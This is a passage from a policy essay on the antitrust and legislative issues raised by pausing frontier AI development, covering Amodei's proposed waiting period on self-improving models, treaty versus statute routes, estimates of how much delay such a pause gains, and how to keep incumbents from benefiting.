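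### Amodei's speed limit

On 30 November Amodei outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and broader power to pace the frontier. Under the speed limit, a company that developed a model with significantly greater capabilities could not use it to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend that period substantially. Lifland (2026) quotes the passage in full in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*.

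This is narrower than a training limit, because A could start a larger run the next day with help from its older models. In antitrust terms, however, it works like the CFC rules, because each company counts its own days and doesn't need to know what its rivals are doing. The agency should define the difficult phrase, "significantly greater capabilities". If A and B met privately to settle what it covered, they would be writing part of the limit themselves.

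Other parts of the plan come closer to the example pause. Amodei wants the government to be able to block training runs that pose an unacceptable risk, through a defined administrative process. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes this as close to a licence to train. Amodei also now prefers thresholds based on a model's capabilities to caps on computing. Capability is arguably the better measure of danger, but a company can more easily obey a computing cap without discussing it with anyone.

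One part of the plan could accidentally weaken the antitrust protection. Amodei thinks compliance with AI regulation should not shield companies from liability, and Mowshowitz (2026), who quotes him in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees. Amodei was writing about tort law, under which people can sue over injuries caused by carelessness. But if Congress turned the idea into a clause preserving liability under every other law, a court could treat it like the clause in *Trinko*. Such a clause would do little harm to a waiting period, since the companies would have made no agreement, but it could defeat a defence for verification talks unless the bill made a clear exception.

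Amodei also wants federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed. A longer waiting period in California would create no antitrust problem, because a company that obeys state law has not conspired either.

Anthropic has committed to a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. Hours after the essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Parekh reports that OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused training of its most capable models in September. Each company may take such steps alone. But OpenAI gave government no role in its proposed limits, so plaintiffs like those in *Buist* would probably cite the proposal as another invitation to agree. Two essays on the same day are weak evidence of an actual agreement.

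### Votes, time, cheating and incumbents

A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if everyone attends. That would be very hard to get for a deal with China. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI in their competition with each other, so aggressive joint action is very difficult.

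For antitrust purposes, though, A and B need a statute more than a treaty. Congress can pass one with a majority in the House and usually 60 votes in the Senate. In December 2020, Congress ordered cuts in hydrofluorocarbons, which warm the climate, and the Senate approved the matching treaty amendment only in September 2022. The United States also joined the International Energy Program without a two-thirds Senate vote.

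A statute would still be hard to pass. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but Parekh points out that any bill also needs the President's signature. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writes that Amodei's proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic.

The time a treaty takes may be a bigger problem than getting the votes for it. The Montreal Protocol took 22 months from signature to its first production limits, even though the EPA already had the power to carry it out. Frontier developers release several generations of models in that time.

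The waiting period might not gain much time either. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that it would delay superintelligence by about four months, because research would continue with models only slightly worse than the newest. Lifland expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about two months, with wide uncertainty. Both estimates depend on the same forecasting model, so they are not independent. In September, Amodei hoped that slowing down would gain an extra year or two.

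These estimates are a stronger argument against a short wait than against legislation, since an agency could lengthen the wait. Lifland wants a pause followed by an international deal, arguing that safety would take many years and that the American lead over China is much shorter. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) had earlier suggested starting with domestic rules and extending them abroad. They argue that American limits would slow China too, because Chinese developers would have weaker American models to learn from or steal. This is plausible for companies that depend on copying, but less so as Chinese developers do more of their own research. The domestic route has a clear antitrust advantage because it would protect A and B from the first day, whatever China did.

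A limit on AI training is harder to verify than the limits on CFCs, which came from a few known factories and were still smuggled. A developer could divide a training run between data centres or rent computing abroad, and local officials might protect a company that brings their region jobs and prestige. Such cheating would make the limit less useful, but it would not expose A to antitrust liability for obeying American law. A could face liability, however, if it agreed with B to ignore the limit until D complied, because the two companies would be coordinating again. The statute should therefore let the government suspend the limit when inspectors find serious cheating.

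Incumbents could benefit from a pause. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed slowing down, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. A law would at least leave the decision to public officials, but it could still favour the companies that asked for it. For example, DuPont, the largest CFC producer, came to support international limits on CFCs and was well placed to sell the substitutes.

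Antitrust law cannot do much about this once Congress has imposed the limit, so the statute has to protect newcomers. A threshold that only the largest developers reach leaves smaller ones free to catch up. If the agency issues allowances, it can reserve some for newcomers, as the EPA did in the hydrofluorocarbon market. Congress can also take some of the profit that scarcity creates. From 1990 it taxed the main CFCs at $1.37 a pound, partly because producers could charge more for a product that the government had made scarce.
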